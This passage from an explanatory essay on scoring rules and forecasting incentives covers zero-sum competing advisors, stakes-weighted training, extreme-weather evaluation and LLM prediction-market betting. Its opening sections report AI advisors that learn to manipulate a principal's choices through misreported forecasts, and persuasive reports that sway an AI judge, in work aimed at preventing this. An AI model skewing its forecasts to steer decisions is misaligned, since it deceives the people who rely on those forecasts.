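Hudson avoids the impossibility result by using at least two advisors, without giving any of them a stake in success. With two advisors, each one's score is its rival's loss minus its own, on the action the principal takes. The two scores always add up to zero. Taking B instead of A makes prediction easier for both advisors, so neither gains from it.

The principal also follows an optimistic rule and believes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action. Suppose both advisors call A hopeless. The principal takes B and both score zero. If one advisor instead reports A's true 50% chance, the principal takes A and the honest advisor scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so the shared lie is unstable. Exaggerating B also fails, because an advisor who gives B a 60% chance gets the principal to take it but then loses 0.3025 to an honest rival.

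Hudson proves that the principal takes the best action in every equilibrium, meaning any set of reports where no advisor can gain by changing only its own. He also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum scores of this kind can achieve this, and concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. If the principal also wants reliable forecasts for rejected actions, the principal need only randomise among actions that would be acceptable if the truth were known. The hospital could therefore compare two reasonable treatments without withholding care it knows to be vital.

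These proofs assume that every advisor knows the true probabilities, and the incentive to lie can return if one knows more than another. Suppose the true chance of success is 50% for A and 5% for B, but the less informed advisor believes and reports 30% for A and 40% for B. If the better-informed rival reports the truth, the principal takes A, and the rival expects to win by (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04. If the rival instead reports 30% for A and 5% for B, the optimistic principal takes B, relying on the other advisor's 40%, and the rival expects to win by (0.4 − 0.05)² = 0.1225. Lying about A makes the rival's expected margin about three times as large and cuts the principal's chance of success from 50% to 5%.

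Two copies of one model would have the same information, and Hudson considers the problem less worrying in that case. But the copies would share any mistakes. The argument also assumes that each advisor treats the other's report as fixed. Two copies that expected to give identical answers would expect a score of zero whether they lied or not, so the competition would give them no reason to be honest.

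Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated principal favoured actions with higher predicted utility. Hudson trained the advisors on log loss and deliberately let the training signal include the effect of their forecasts on the principal's choice.

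Advisors trained this way without competition became the most accurate about whichever action the principal took. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's utility stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy and the principal's utility kept rising. The differences were statistically significant, and the results changed little when Hudson used Brier loss or averaged the advisors' forecasts.

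A second experiment started with advisors that had already learned to manipulate the principal. Hudson compared three ways of reducing the manipulation: competition against an identical copy, competition between two slightly different versions of the network, and removing the part of the training signal that ran through the principal's choice. The third method stands in for training on historical data. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as removing part of the signal, as expected, because the two methods adjust the network in nearly the same way. Competition between slightly different versions reduced manipulation faster and further than removing part of the signal, and gave the principal higher utility.

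These experiments are good evidence that competition can prevent manipulation that training would otherwise reward. They are weaker evidence that competition works better than training with fixed data. That advantage appeared in advisors that had already learned to manipulate, and only with one of the two forms of competition. Hudson's explanation, that small disagreements help the network unlearn bad behavior, is speculative.

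All these payments also need an outcome that the advisor cannot rewrite. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, considers language models that give paid advice on matters such as which contractor should move a company's software to a new system. If the model that judges the finished work also reads the winning contractor's original report, persuasive writing can influence the verdict as well as the choice. Della Penna proves that honest advice remains best if

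γ > D + 2Lε.

Here γ is how much more honesty pays than lying when the verdict is independent, D is the advisor's outside interest in the decision, L is the sensitivity of the payment to the verdict, and ε is the most that the advisor's own report can shift the probabilities of the possible verdicts. If γ is £100, L is £1,000 and ε is 3%, influence over the verdict can reduce honesty's £100 advantage by up to £60, so honesty still pays if the outside interest is below £40. Doubling all payments would raise that limit to £80. But if ε were 6%, influence could reduce the advantage by up to £120, which is more than all of it, and higher payments would not help because they raise γ and L together.

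### Advisors with no incentive at deployment

The other option is to train an advisor on a fixed set of past decisions and results, and then use it without paying or updating it. LawZero would train its predictor this way. The training does not reward the advisor for getting the principal to take B, and the principal can always take the action that looks best. The advisor can also forecast the full range of results for each action, including the chance that a dam collapses. Shares cannot reliably elicit such forecasts.

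An advisor trained this way might still learn to choose its answers for their effects. Hudson lists several ways this could happen. For example, the network might learn to search for high-scoring answers, or it might behave well on historical data but differently once it can influence events. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that unintended inner goals are easier to avoid in predictive models than in any other kind its authors know of, because the prediction objective is simple. That is a reason to prefer this option over other designs, but it doesn't guarantee that such goals won't arise.

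Missing data is a more ordinary problem. Suppose doctors have always given extra care to the sickest patients, 20% of whom died, and ordinary care to milder cases, 10% of whom died. An advisor that matched these records would report that extra care doubles the risk of death, even though it saves most of the patients who receive it. To avoid this mistake, the advisor needs to know how the doctors chose, or have data from trials that assigned care at random. Randomisation is useful here too, but researchers can do it before anyone knows which treatment is better, and without scaling up any payments.

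Retraining the advisor on its own deployment records corrects only some of its errors. If the advisor is too optimistic about an action, the principal takes it, and the results can be used to correct the error. Excessive pessimism goes uncorrected because the principal avoids the action, so there are no results to learn from.

Evaluators can also bring back the original incentive without paying anyone, through how they choose which advisor to keep. Suppose a hospital tries one advisor in each of two similar wards. The first correctly recommends extra care and has an average Brier loss of 0.16. The second wrongly believes that extra care is useless, but correctly forecasts a 90% death rate without it and has a loss of 0.09. If the hospital keeps the more accurate advisor, it will keep the second, even though most patients in that ward died. Choosing by survival would avoid this but breach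 consequence invariance. Testing both advisors on the records of an earlier randomised trial would expose the second one's error without rewarding either for what happens in its ward.

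## What stakes-weighted training does to a forecaster

Training on a fixed set of past cases removes the reward for steering events, but developers must still choose a loss function. They can use plain Brier or log loss, or build the users' stakes into the loss in the hope of better decisions. Whether including stakes helps depends mainly on whether the model can represent the true probabilities and has enough data to learn them.

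Suppose the town by the river has a 1% chance of flooding on 60% of wet-season days, a 10% chance on 30% and a 50% chance on the other 10%. A model that can tell the three kinds of day apart, and has unlimited data, will learn to report 1%, 10% and 50% under Brier loss, log loss or any other strictly proper loss. Giving some kinds of day more weight in training won't change these forecasts, because the model already reports the correct probability for each kind.

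A cruder model might only be able to sort days into two groups. It could single out the most dangerous days, forecasting 50% for them and 4% for the rest, or the safest days, forecasting 1% for them and 20% for the rest, and it would be calibrated either way.

| | Singles out the most dangerous days | Singles out the safest days |
|---|---|---|
| Brier loss above the minimum | 0.0016 | 0.0120 |
| Log loss above the minimum | 0.020 | 0.033 |
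| Shopkeeper's avoidable cost per day | £180 | £0 |
| Farmer's avoidable cost per day | £0 | £0 |
| Factory manager's avoidable cost per day | £0 | £1,000 |

The version that suits the factory manager scores better under both Brier and log loss, but the version that suits the shopkeeper would score better under a threshold weight confined to cost ratios below 5%. Neither version is dishonest, because a limited model must make errors somewhere and the weight determines where they occur.

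### Training on the cost of decisions

Researchers in operations research, who study problems such as routing and stock control, call this approach decision-focused learning. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed a loss that measures the decision error a prediction causes. Let c be the actual costs of the options, ĉ the predicted costs, and w*(·) the cheapest decision for a given set of costs. The loss is

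c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c),

which is regret extended to decisions with many options, such as a route through a city.

Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives an example with two roads. One always costs 1 to use, and the cost of the other depends on a number x that summarises conditions such as the weather. Drivers should switch roads at about x = 1. A model fitted by least squares puts the switch at x = 4. A second model puts it in nearly the right place, even though it fits the costs poorly overall and much worse than the first model does.

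This loss is hard to train on because a small change in a prediction usually leaves the decision, and therefore the loss, unchanged, which gives the training algorithm no direction in which to improve. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derived a smoother substitute and proved that, under mild conditions, minimising it also minimises the original loss. In their experiments on shortest paths and investment portfolios, training on the substitute could improve decisions significantly, particularly when the model could not represent the true relationship.

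The loss is also unaffected by prediction errors that do not change the chosen decision. For example, multiplying every predicted road cost by ten does not change the best route, so it does not change the loss. A driver deciding whether to stay at home needs the actual cost, but this training does not reward the model for predicting it accurately.

### When plain estimation wins

Suppose the town is building a flood wall, and each metre of height costs a twentieth as much per year as the damage from a metre of overflow. Total cost is lowest when the river tops the wall in 5% of years. If the river's yearly peaks follow a bell curve, the town can estimate the mean and spread from its records and calculate the height. Or it can choose the wall that would have cost least in the recorded years, which is the height that the river exceeded in 5% of them. This second estimate has about 1.9 times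 the variance because it uses most years only to count whether the river was above or below a given height. The town would need nearly twice as many years of records to be equally precise.

If the peaks instead follow an exponential distribution, which has a heavier upper tail, a wall based on the bell curve would end up too low. The river would top it in about 7% of years, and more data would not correct the error. The wall based directly on past costs would approach the right height as data accumulated.

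Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, proved that this pattern is general for a wide class of smooth problems. They compared three methods:

- **Estimate, then optimise** fits a probability model by maximum likelihood, which amounts to training on log loss, and then finds the best decision under that model.
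- **Integrated estimation** picks the version of the model whose decisions would have cost least on past data.
- **Sample average approximation** uses no model and picks the decision that would have cost least on past data.

If the family of models includes the true model and there is plenty of data, estimating first gives the lowest regret and sample averaging the highest. This holds for the whole distribution of regret as well as for its average. If the family does not include the true model, the order reverses.

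Real models are nearly always somewhat wrong, so the size of the error matters. Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, compared the model's error with the sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n data points. When the model's error is much smaller, estimating first is still best. When it is much larger, sample averaging is best and estimating first is worst. When the two errors are similar, estimating first has the lowest variance, sample averaging has the lowest bias, and integrated estimation is between them on both. Some errors in a model also have almost no effect on the decision. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, found that integrated estimation reduces the two largest components of regret when the model is wrong, but that estimating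 first can do better when the model is nearly right.

The better way to train a model with a fixed flaw can therefore depend on how much data there is. Plain estimation is safer when there are few records, because sampling error then matters more than the flaw. As records accumulate, the flaw becomes the larger source of error, and training on decision losses starts to work better.

### Five proper scores for one language model

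Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested whether the choice of proper scoring rule matters when training a large language model. They collected 8,041 yes-or-no questions about news events from July 2024 to January 2026, such as whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff. They used 7,076 for training and 965 for testing. Of the training questions, 27.0% had the answer yes, as did 28.5% of the test questions.

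Turtel and colleagues trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each on a different strictly proper score. They kept the data, the number of steps and the other settings the same. For each question, the model read summaries of news from before a cutoff date, reasoned in writing and gave a probability. It made eight attempts at each training question, and the training algorithm reinforced the attempts whose forecasts scored better than the average of the eight.

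Besides log and Brier, they used the spherical score and two scores from the beta family. A Beta(α, β) score gives a cost ratio of c a weight proportional to

c^(α−1) × (1 − c)^(β−1),

so it is a threshold weight. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities. Its weight peaks at 12.5%, and 56% of the total falls below a cost ratio of 20%, compared with 20% for the Brier score. Beta(8,8) concentrates on cost ratios near 50%. In the results below, calibration error is the average gap between forecast and observed frequency across ten bins. Lower is better in every column except AUC.

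| Training score | Brier loss | Log loss | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Training on any of the five scores significantly improved the Brier loss, but neither model trained on a beta score ranked first on that score. The Beta(2,8) model came third on the Beta(2,8) score, behind the log and Brier models, and the Beta(8,8) model came last of the five on the Beta(8,8) score. These results pool five forecasts per question. When Turtel and colleagues used only one, the Beta(2,8) model came first on its own score, so its third-place ranking is fragile.

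The main comparison used only one training run per score. When the researchers retrained the log and Brier models with three random seeds each, the log models had the lower average Brier loss (0.1651 against 0.1662), reversing the order in the table. The three Brier runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider spread than that among the best four models in the table, so the experiment can't rank those four on Brier loss. The log models were also better calibrated on average (0.043 against 0.066), although the worst log run was worse than the best Brier run.

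Beta(8,8) looks worse than the rest. One plausible reason is that it puts less than 0.5% of its weight on probabilities below 20%, so training gives the model little guidance on the many questions where the event is unlikely. But the result comes from a single run, and that model's answers were about seven times as long as the spherical model's, so the two runs differed in the computation they used as well as in the training score. Turtel and colleagues also did not tune the training settings separately for each score.

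The experiment did not test decisions at low thresholds, so it doesn't show whether Beta(2,8) would help someone like the shopkeeper. The 965 test questions would also be too few for a precise test. If 200 of them had a 2% chance of a yes, only about four would resolve yes on average. Although Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, its weight falls to zero as the cost ratio approaches zero, and below about 1.5% it gives less weight than the Brier score. Log loss has more suitable weights for someone guarding against a one-in-a-thousand disaster.

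This was reinforcement learning, but the model could not increase its reward by influencing events. The events had all been settled already, and a separate system determined the answers from later news without access to the forecasts.

### Extreme winds

Meteorologists have tested weighted training on strong winds, which are rare but do much of the damage. In *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds by Training Statistical Post-Processing Models*, Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025) worked with two-day forecasts for 124 British weather stations. They used a simple statistical model to turn the average and spread of 18 simulations into a probability distribution for wind speed.

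They first tried an outcome weight, which counted errors more heavily when the observed wind was strong. When extreme winds arrived, the resulting forecasts were 26% better on the continuous ranked probability score. But the model predicted extreme winds far too often. Across all occasions, its Brier score for predicting extreme winds was 18% worse than the unweighted model's.

They then used a threshold weight, which scored forecasts only on wind speeds above a chosen level. With the level set at each station's 90th percentile, the score for those high speeds improved by about 1.3% on average. For the truncated bell curve, one of the two distributions they tried, the score over all wind speeds worsened by 3.6%. Wessel and colleagues call this a trade-off between the body and the tail of the distribution. Models that gained more on extremes tended to lose more overall.

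In theory, log loss would have been the most efficient way to fit the assumed distributions if they had been right, but it did worse than the ordinary continuous ranked probability score. This suggests that the model was wrong in some way, which is when weights should matter. Weighted training improved forecasts of extremes consistently only when the researchers pooled data from many stations, and it needed more stations for the 90th percentile than for the 80th.

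Two compromises avoided much of the loss. One was to train on the ordinary score plus 20 times the threshold-weighted score. For the bell-curve model, this kept nearly all the improvement on extremes and reduced the overall loss from 3.6% to 1.6%. The other was to train two models, one with the weight and one without, and average their forecasts. Most of the improvement remained even when the unweighted model's forecast made up 60% of the average. Averaging also lets a forecaster change the balance later without retraining.

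*Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (Hakvoort, François and colleagues, 2025) compared linear models with neural networks on winter winds in the Netherlands. The linear models showed the same trade-off more strongly. Scoring one linear model only on speeds above 12 metres per second improved its forecasts of winds above 15 metres per second, but worsened its Brier scores by about 50% at some lower speeds.

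For the neural networks, a search over many weights led to a much gentler one, which rises from about 1.2 in calm air to 1.9 at 20 metres per second. Averages of ten networks trained with this weight forecast winds above 12 metres per second better than unweighted networks, and were not noticeably worse at lower speeds. Hakvoort and colleagues found this surprising and want to see whether it recurs in other settings. Their results for the strongest winds are uncertain because such winds are rare in the test data.

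The weights did not transfer between models. Counting strong winds about 50 times as much as light ones had worked well for the linear models, but it made the networks' forecasts worse at nearly all speeds and no better at the rest, presumably because the networks had been learning about strong winds partly from moderate ones. The gentle weight made almost no difference to a linear model. Replacing the linear model with a network improved the Brier score by 10–15%, while adding a well-chosen weight to the network improved it by about 5% for strong winds. But the heavily weighted linear model was still the best above 17 metres per second.

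### How large a weight should be

HRRRCast is an AI system from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration that forecasts storms across the country. In *Towards Operational Data-Driven Regional Weather Forecasting*, Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report that more than 90% of its training samples contain little or no rain or storm activity, so a plain squared error mostly rewards getting quiet weather right. They gave errors on hourly rainfall and radar reflectivity (a measure of storm intensity) a weight that rises smoothly from 1 for common conditions to 3 for the most intense. Other variables, such as temperature, kept the ordinary loss.

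Because this weight grows with the intensity of the event, it resembles an outcome weight and can distort the forecast. Suppose there is a 10% chance of 20 mm of rain and otherwise none. The single figure with the lowest expected squared error is 2 mm. With a weight of 3 on the rainy case it becomes

(3 × 0.1 × 20)/(3 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 5 mm,

and with a weight of 5 it becomes 7.1 mm. Some systems for forecasting the next few hours use weights of up to 800, which would make it 19.8 mm, almost as if the rain were certain. HRRRCast generates several possible futures instead of one average, so this formula doesn't apply to it directly, but the weight should pull its forecasts in the same direction.

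Carpenter and colleagues chose the weight by experimenting with a coarser version of the system. They measured how well the forecast area of heavy rain or strong reflectivity matched the observed area, allowing for small errors in position. Weighting improved this match, especially after the first few hours of the forecast. A maximum weight of 3 generally worked best for reflectivity, and raising it to 5 made little difference for rain. But a maximum of 5 made the distribution of reflectivity less realistic, and an earlier formula with no maximum made storms and rain unrealistically intense.

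Moderate weights can improve forecasts of extremes even when the loss is improper. Plain squared error encourages a model to smooth away rare peaks, and the modest bias that the weights add in the other direction may offset this. The weights do not guarantee calibrated probabilities, however. When the finished system gave its highest probabilities that more than 25 mm of rain would fall in three hours, that much fell only about 39% of the time. Its ensemble members were too similar to each other, which also causes overconfidence, and the researchers did not measure how much the weighting contributed.

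### Weights, more data or a different threshold

When the probabilities are already good, each user can act on their own threshold without retraining the model. Changing a threshold requires no data and is easy to reverse. It cannot help when the model gives different risks the same probability, as the cruder flood model did when it reported 4% both for days with a 1% chance and for days with a 10% chance.

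Developers can find out why a model performs badly near an important threshold by training it on increasing amounts of data. If its regret there keeps falling, it needs more data, and discarding the information in ordinary cases would worsen the shortage. If its regret levels off while still high, the model is probably too simple or lacks a useful input.

More data help most where they could change a decision. Liu recommends comparing the uncertainty of each prediction with its distance from the nearest threshold where the decision would change. Suppose the shopkeeper should put up the barrier when the chance of a flood is above 2.5%, and the model puts that chance between 15% and 45% on one kind of day and between 1% and 5% on another. The first range is much wider, but the shopkeeper should put up the barrier whichever value in it is correct. The second range includes the threshold, so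 more records of that kind of day would be more useful.

Cases very close to a threshold may still not be worth the effort. If the true chance is 3%, it takes roughly 4,700 similar days to distinguish it reliably from 2.5%, and leaving the barrier in the shed on such a day costs the shopkeeper only £100 on average. Developers should consider both how likely a wrong decision is and how much it would cost.

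They should also choose the extra cases by what forecasters knew beforehand, such as heavy rain upstream, so that the selection works like a question weight. Selecting by whether a flood followed would work like an outcome weight. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that models trained on smaller areas around active storms may need special weights less, because their data already contain many intense events.

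If regret levels off, the Dutch results suggest trying a better model before a weighted loss. Weighting is most useful when the model has to stay simple, there is plenty of data, and the developers know which thresholds matter. In that case, a threshold weight is the safest kind, preferably mild or combined with the ordinary score. The developers should also check the forecasts at other thresholds. An outcome weight makes sense mainly when a single decision depends on the forecast, or when the developers can correct the probabilities before anyone else uses them.

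## What scores based on extreme events and trading profit show

Evaluators can also take the stakes into account after training, when they decide which forecasts to grade and how. Two popular methods are to grade forecasts only on the disasters that happened and to calculate how much money the forecasts would have made. Both methods can rank a worse forecaster above a better one.

### The forecaster's dilemma

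In October 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter over an earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, after prosecutors accused them of failing to warn the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later. Lerch and colleagues use the case to illustrate what they call the forecaster's dilemma. After a disaster, people ask who predicted it, but seldom ask how often the same person predicted disasters that never came. Always predicting calamity then becomes a worthwhile strategy, and even the most skilful forecaster will eventually look incompetent.

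They demonstrated it with 10,000 simulated outcomes from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A third of the variance was predictable. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part of each outcome and forecast it. Another forecaster always forecast zero. The "extremist" added 2.5 to the perfect forecast.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
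|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The highest 5% of outcomes average about 2.1, but most of that is unforeseeable chance. On those occasions the perfect forecast averages about 0.7, which is 1.4 too low, and the extremist's forecast averages 3.2, which is only 1.1 too high. The extremist's absurd forecasts on the other 95% of occasions are left out of the score.

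The dilemma weakens as events become more predictable. In this example, the extremist scores better on the highest outcomes only if chance accounts for more than about 61% of the variance. Scoring forecasts only on disasters is therefore more misleading for events that are hard to foresee, such as earthquakes, than for predictable ones, such as tides.

Lerch and colleagues restored the correct ranking by giving each forecaster a full probability distribution and applying a threshold weight to values above the same cut-off. The extremist's loss was then 0.575, against 0.018 for the perfect forecaster. But the forecaster who knew nothing about individual cases did almost as well as the perfect one, with a loss of 0.019. A score confined to rare values discards most of the evidence about which forecaster is better. In a related simulation with very extreme thresholds, a statistical test based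 on plain log loss identified the correct forecast much more often than tests based on weighted scores.

Evaluators can select cases by the forecast without putting good forecasters at a disadvantage. For example, they can collect every day on which a model predicted a record and check how often one occurred.

### Record heat, cold and wind

The dilemma helps explain a disagreement about AI weather models. In 2026 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues concluded in *Science Advances* that physics-based models forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than AI models do. But in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), Biegert, Allen and colleagues found that AI models gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings.

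Zhang then joined some of the researchers on the other side to compare the methods on the same data. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, tested three AI models, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, against the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They used forecasts from 708 start times in 2022, looking one to ten days ahead, for all land outside Antarctica. A record was a value beyond anything seen at that place in that month from 1979 to 2017. The ranking depended on the score:

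| Score | Result for record events |
|---|---|
| Squared error, only where a record fell | The physics-based model was generally best at all lead times, and Pangu-Weather generally worst |
| Threshold-weighted squared error, all cases | All three AI models beat the physics-based model at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally best |
| Threshold-weighted probability score, after recalibration | Mixed: Aurora and GraphCast led on cold at medium and long lead times, Aurora led on heat at ten days, and the models drew closer on wind |

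The first row reproduces Zhang's earlier finding, which also came from grading only the records that fell. The rates of misses and false alarms show why the second row differs. For every 1,000 heat records that fell, pooled over all lead times, they imply:

| Model | Records forecast correctly | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast | 301 | 699 | 298 |
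| Aurora | 268 | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 | 816 | 182 |

The physics-based model predicted heat records about one and a half times as often as they occurred, while Aurora predicted them less than half as often. A score based only on observed records leaves out the 990 false alarms.

Which model is better depends on the user's cost ratio. A user who switched from Aurora's record-heat warnings to the physics-based model's would catch 263 more records but respond to 878 more false alarms, or about 3.3 for each extra record. The switch is worthwhile if the user's cost ratio is below about 0.23. For record cold and wind, the threshold is about 0.33. So a user with the farmer's cost ratio of 0.10 should prefer the physics-based warnings, and one with the factory manager's 0.40 should prefer Aurora's.

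### Similar information, different errors

Biegert and colleagues split the threshold-weighted error into miscalibration and discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes. Discrimination was similar for all four models, though Pangu-Weather's was consistently the lowest. Most of the difference in scores came from miscalibration, which rose sharply with lead time for the physics-based model.

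They attribute the AI models' missed records mainly to training. A model trained on squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If the record is 40°C and there is a 30% chance of 42°C and a 70% chance of 37°C, the average is 38.5°C, so the model does not forecast a record. A physics-based model simulates one possible future, which might reach 42°C.

This cannot fully explain why the physics-based model wins on observed records. If the temperature does reach 42°C, the average has a squared error of 12.25. A random draw from the two possibilities would be exactly right 30% of the time and 5°C too low otherwise, for an expected squared error of 17.5. So the physics-based model must also have had better information about those cases or leaned further towards extremes than such a draw would, or the AI models' forecasts must have been even less extreme than the true averages.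 For heat, the physics-based model clearly did lean towards extremes.

The threshold-weighted squared error has its own bias, in that it can penalize a false alarm more than a miss of the same size. If a forecast is 2°C below the record and the temperature turns out 2°C above it, ordinary squared error is 16 and the threshold-weighted error is 4. If the forecast is 2°C above the record and the temperature 2°C below, ordinary squared error is again 16, but the threshold-weighted error is 12. Biegert and colleagues warn against reading this threefold penalty as an economic cost ratio. The penalty results from splitting squared error at the threshold while keeping the average as the best forecast. For heatwaves, where a miss can lead to deaths, most health services would want misses penalized more than false alarms.

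This score also gives forecasters no reason to mention a record that is merely possible. In the example, every forecast of 40°C or less has an expected loss of 1.2, while a forecast of 42°C has an expected loss of 11.2. The forecast therefore omits the 30% chance of a record, although many users would want to act on it. This happens because forecasters must give a single temperature instead of a probability.

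The third score in the comparison converts each model's temperatures into probabilities, using the relation between forecasts and outcomes in the test data, and then grades those probabilities. This removes most of the advantage a model gains from training on squared error. But the score measures what a model's forecasts could be worth after ideal correction, and a town that receives the raw forecasts won't get that benefit.

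The choice of score does not explain every conflict in this literature. In 2024, Leonardo Olivetti and Gabriele Messori also graded only observed extremes, yet found AI models slightly ahead on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind. Record-breaking events are much rarer than that, so how extreme the events are probably matters too. The test on 2022 forecasts covers only one year and one physics-based model. It also checks forecasts against weather maps closely tied to that model, which may slightly favour the model.

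### Accuracy and returns in Prophet Arena

Trading profit seems to avoid these problems, since a trader loses money on false alarms as well as misses. On exchanges such as Kalshi in the United States, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a "yes" contract costs 40 cents, traders collectively put the chance at about 40%. A forecaster with a more accurate estimate should be able to make money by trading on it.

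In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested this with a benchmark called Prophet Arena. By October 2025 it had covered 1,367 Kalshi events, about three quarters of them in sport. Every language model received the same news and market prices and gave a probability for each possible outcome. The researchers simulated a $1 bet on each contract, betting "yes" if the model's probability was above the market's and "no" otherwise. The table shows some of the 23 model entries, which were ranked together with the market's probabilities.

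| Forecaster | Brier loss | Rank | Money back per $1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.184 | 1 | $0.943 | 6 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 3 | $0.899 | 10 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 6 | $0.864 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 10 | $0.982 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | 16 | $0.970 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 24 | $0.884 | 14 |

No model broke even. A forecaster that repeated the market's probabilities would have lost 10 cents on the dollar, so part of the models' losses presumably came from trading costs or overpriced contracts. The ranking by return is unreliable because the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.1 runs from about $0.89 to $1.08, which includes the estimates for 12 of the other 23 entries.

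Rankings by accuracy and by trading profit can differ even without luck or trading costs. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an event has a 60% chance of happening and the market price is 50 cents. One forecaster says 45% and another says 90%. The first is more accurate, with an expected Brier loss of 0.26 against 0.33, but buys "no" and loses 10 cents per contract on average. The second buys "yes" and gains 10 cents on average, despite being less accurate than the market, whose expected Brier loss is 0.25.

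This happens because buying a contract is a decision with a cost ratio equal to the contract's price. At 50 cents, a forecaster who says 51% makes the same bet as one who says 99%. Bets of a fixed size therefore test each forecast only at the cost ratio set by the market price.

### Turning an accuracy edge into profit

Fixed bets can also lose money for a forecaster who is more accurate than the market overall. Suppose the market puts 11 events at 50%. For one, the forecaster correctly says 90%. For the other ten, she says 51%, but the true chance is 45%. Her total expected Brier loss is lower than the market's because the ten errors add little to it. Yet if she buys one $1 contract on each event, she gains an average of 40 cents on the first and loses an average of 5 cents on each of the others, for an expected loss of 10 cents overall.

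Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, show how to size the bets so that this cannot happen. Let p be the forecast, q the market price, and y the outcome (1 or 0). For a forecaster who beats the market on Brier loss, the rule is to buy 2(p − q) contracts, or the equivalent number of "no" contracts if that is negative. The profit is then

2(p − q)(y − q) = [(q − y)² − (p − y)²] + (p − q)².

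The term in square brackets is the market's Brier loss minus the forecaster's. The last term, a bonus for disagreeing with the market, is never negative. So a forecaster with a lower Brier loss than the market must make a profit, before trading costs. In the 11-event example, the forecaster buys 0.8 of a contract on the first event and 0.02 on each of the others, and expects to gain 31 cents.

A real trader pays a higher price as an order grows, because the order uses up the cheapest offers. Gu and colleagues subtract this extra cost, and the guarantee holds as long as the cost is no larger than the bonus. They derive a similar betting rule for every strictly proper score. They also prove that any rule that guarantees an expected profit to every forecaster with an edge is essentially the same as theirs.

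Other betting rules that look sensible can lose money even when the forecaster is more accurate than the market. Suppose an event has three possible outcomes, with prices of 10, 89 and 1 cents and true chances of 5%, 10% and 85%. A forecaster who gives them chances of 61%, 39% and 0% is badly wrong but still has a lower Brier loss than the market. Betting only on the first outcome, where the forecaster disagrees most with the market, loses an average of 5 cents per contract. The proper rule also bets almost as heavily against the second outcome, which gains an average of 79 cents per contract.

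Gu and colleagues tested the rule on 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI forecasters, some of which were the same model with different prompts. They simulated bets at past prices on Kalshi and Polymarket, a rival exchange, assuming the bets did not move prices. The returns below are percentages of the money spent, and letters mark versions of the prompt.

| Forecaster | From accuracy | From disagreement | Total return |
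|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | +45.6 | −6.8 |

Five of the 18 forecasters were significantly more accurate than the market, and all five made a significant profit. Equal bets on every contract would have returned only about 9%, 2% and 4% for the first three in the table. The Kelly criterion, a classic rule for making wealth grow as fast as possible, lost everything for Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) because it sizes bets as if the forecast were true, which makes them too large when the forecast is wrong. For weaker forecasters, the proper rule often did no better than equal bets, as the theory would suggest, because they had no edge over the market.

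These results are good evidence that some AI models had information that market prices did not reflect, but weaker evidence of how much money a trader could have made, because an order large enough to matter would have moved the price. They also show that profit is only loosely related to accuracy. GPT-5.5 (B) was less accurate than the market on the measure in the table but still made a significant profit, all of it from the bonus for disagreement. In a separate simulation, four artificial forecasters had the same Brier score, slightly worse than the market's, but differed in how often and how far they departed from its prices. Their losses ranged from 30% to 77%.

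### A live test with $200

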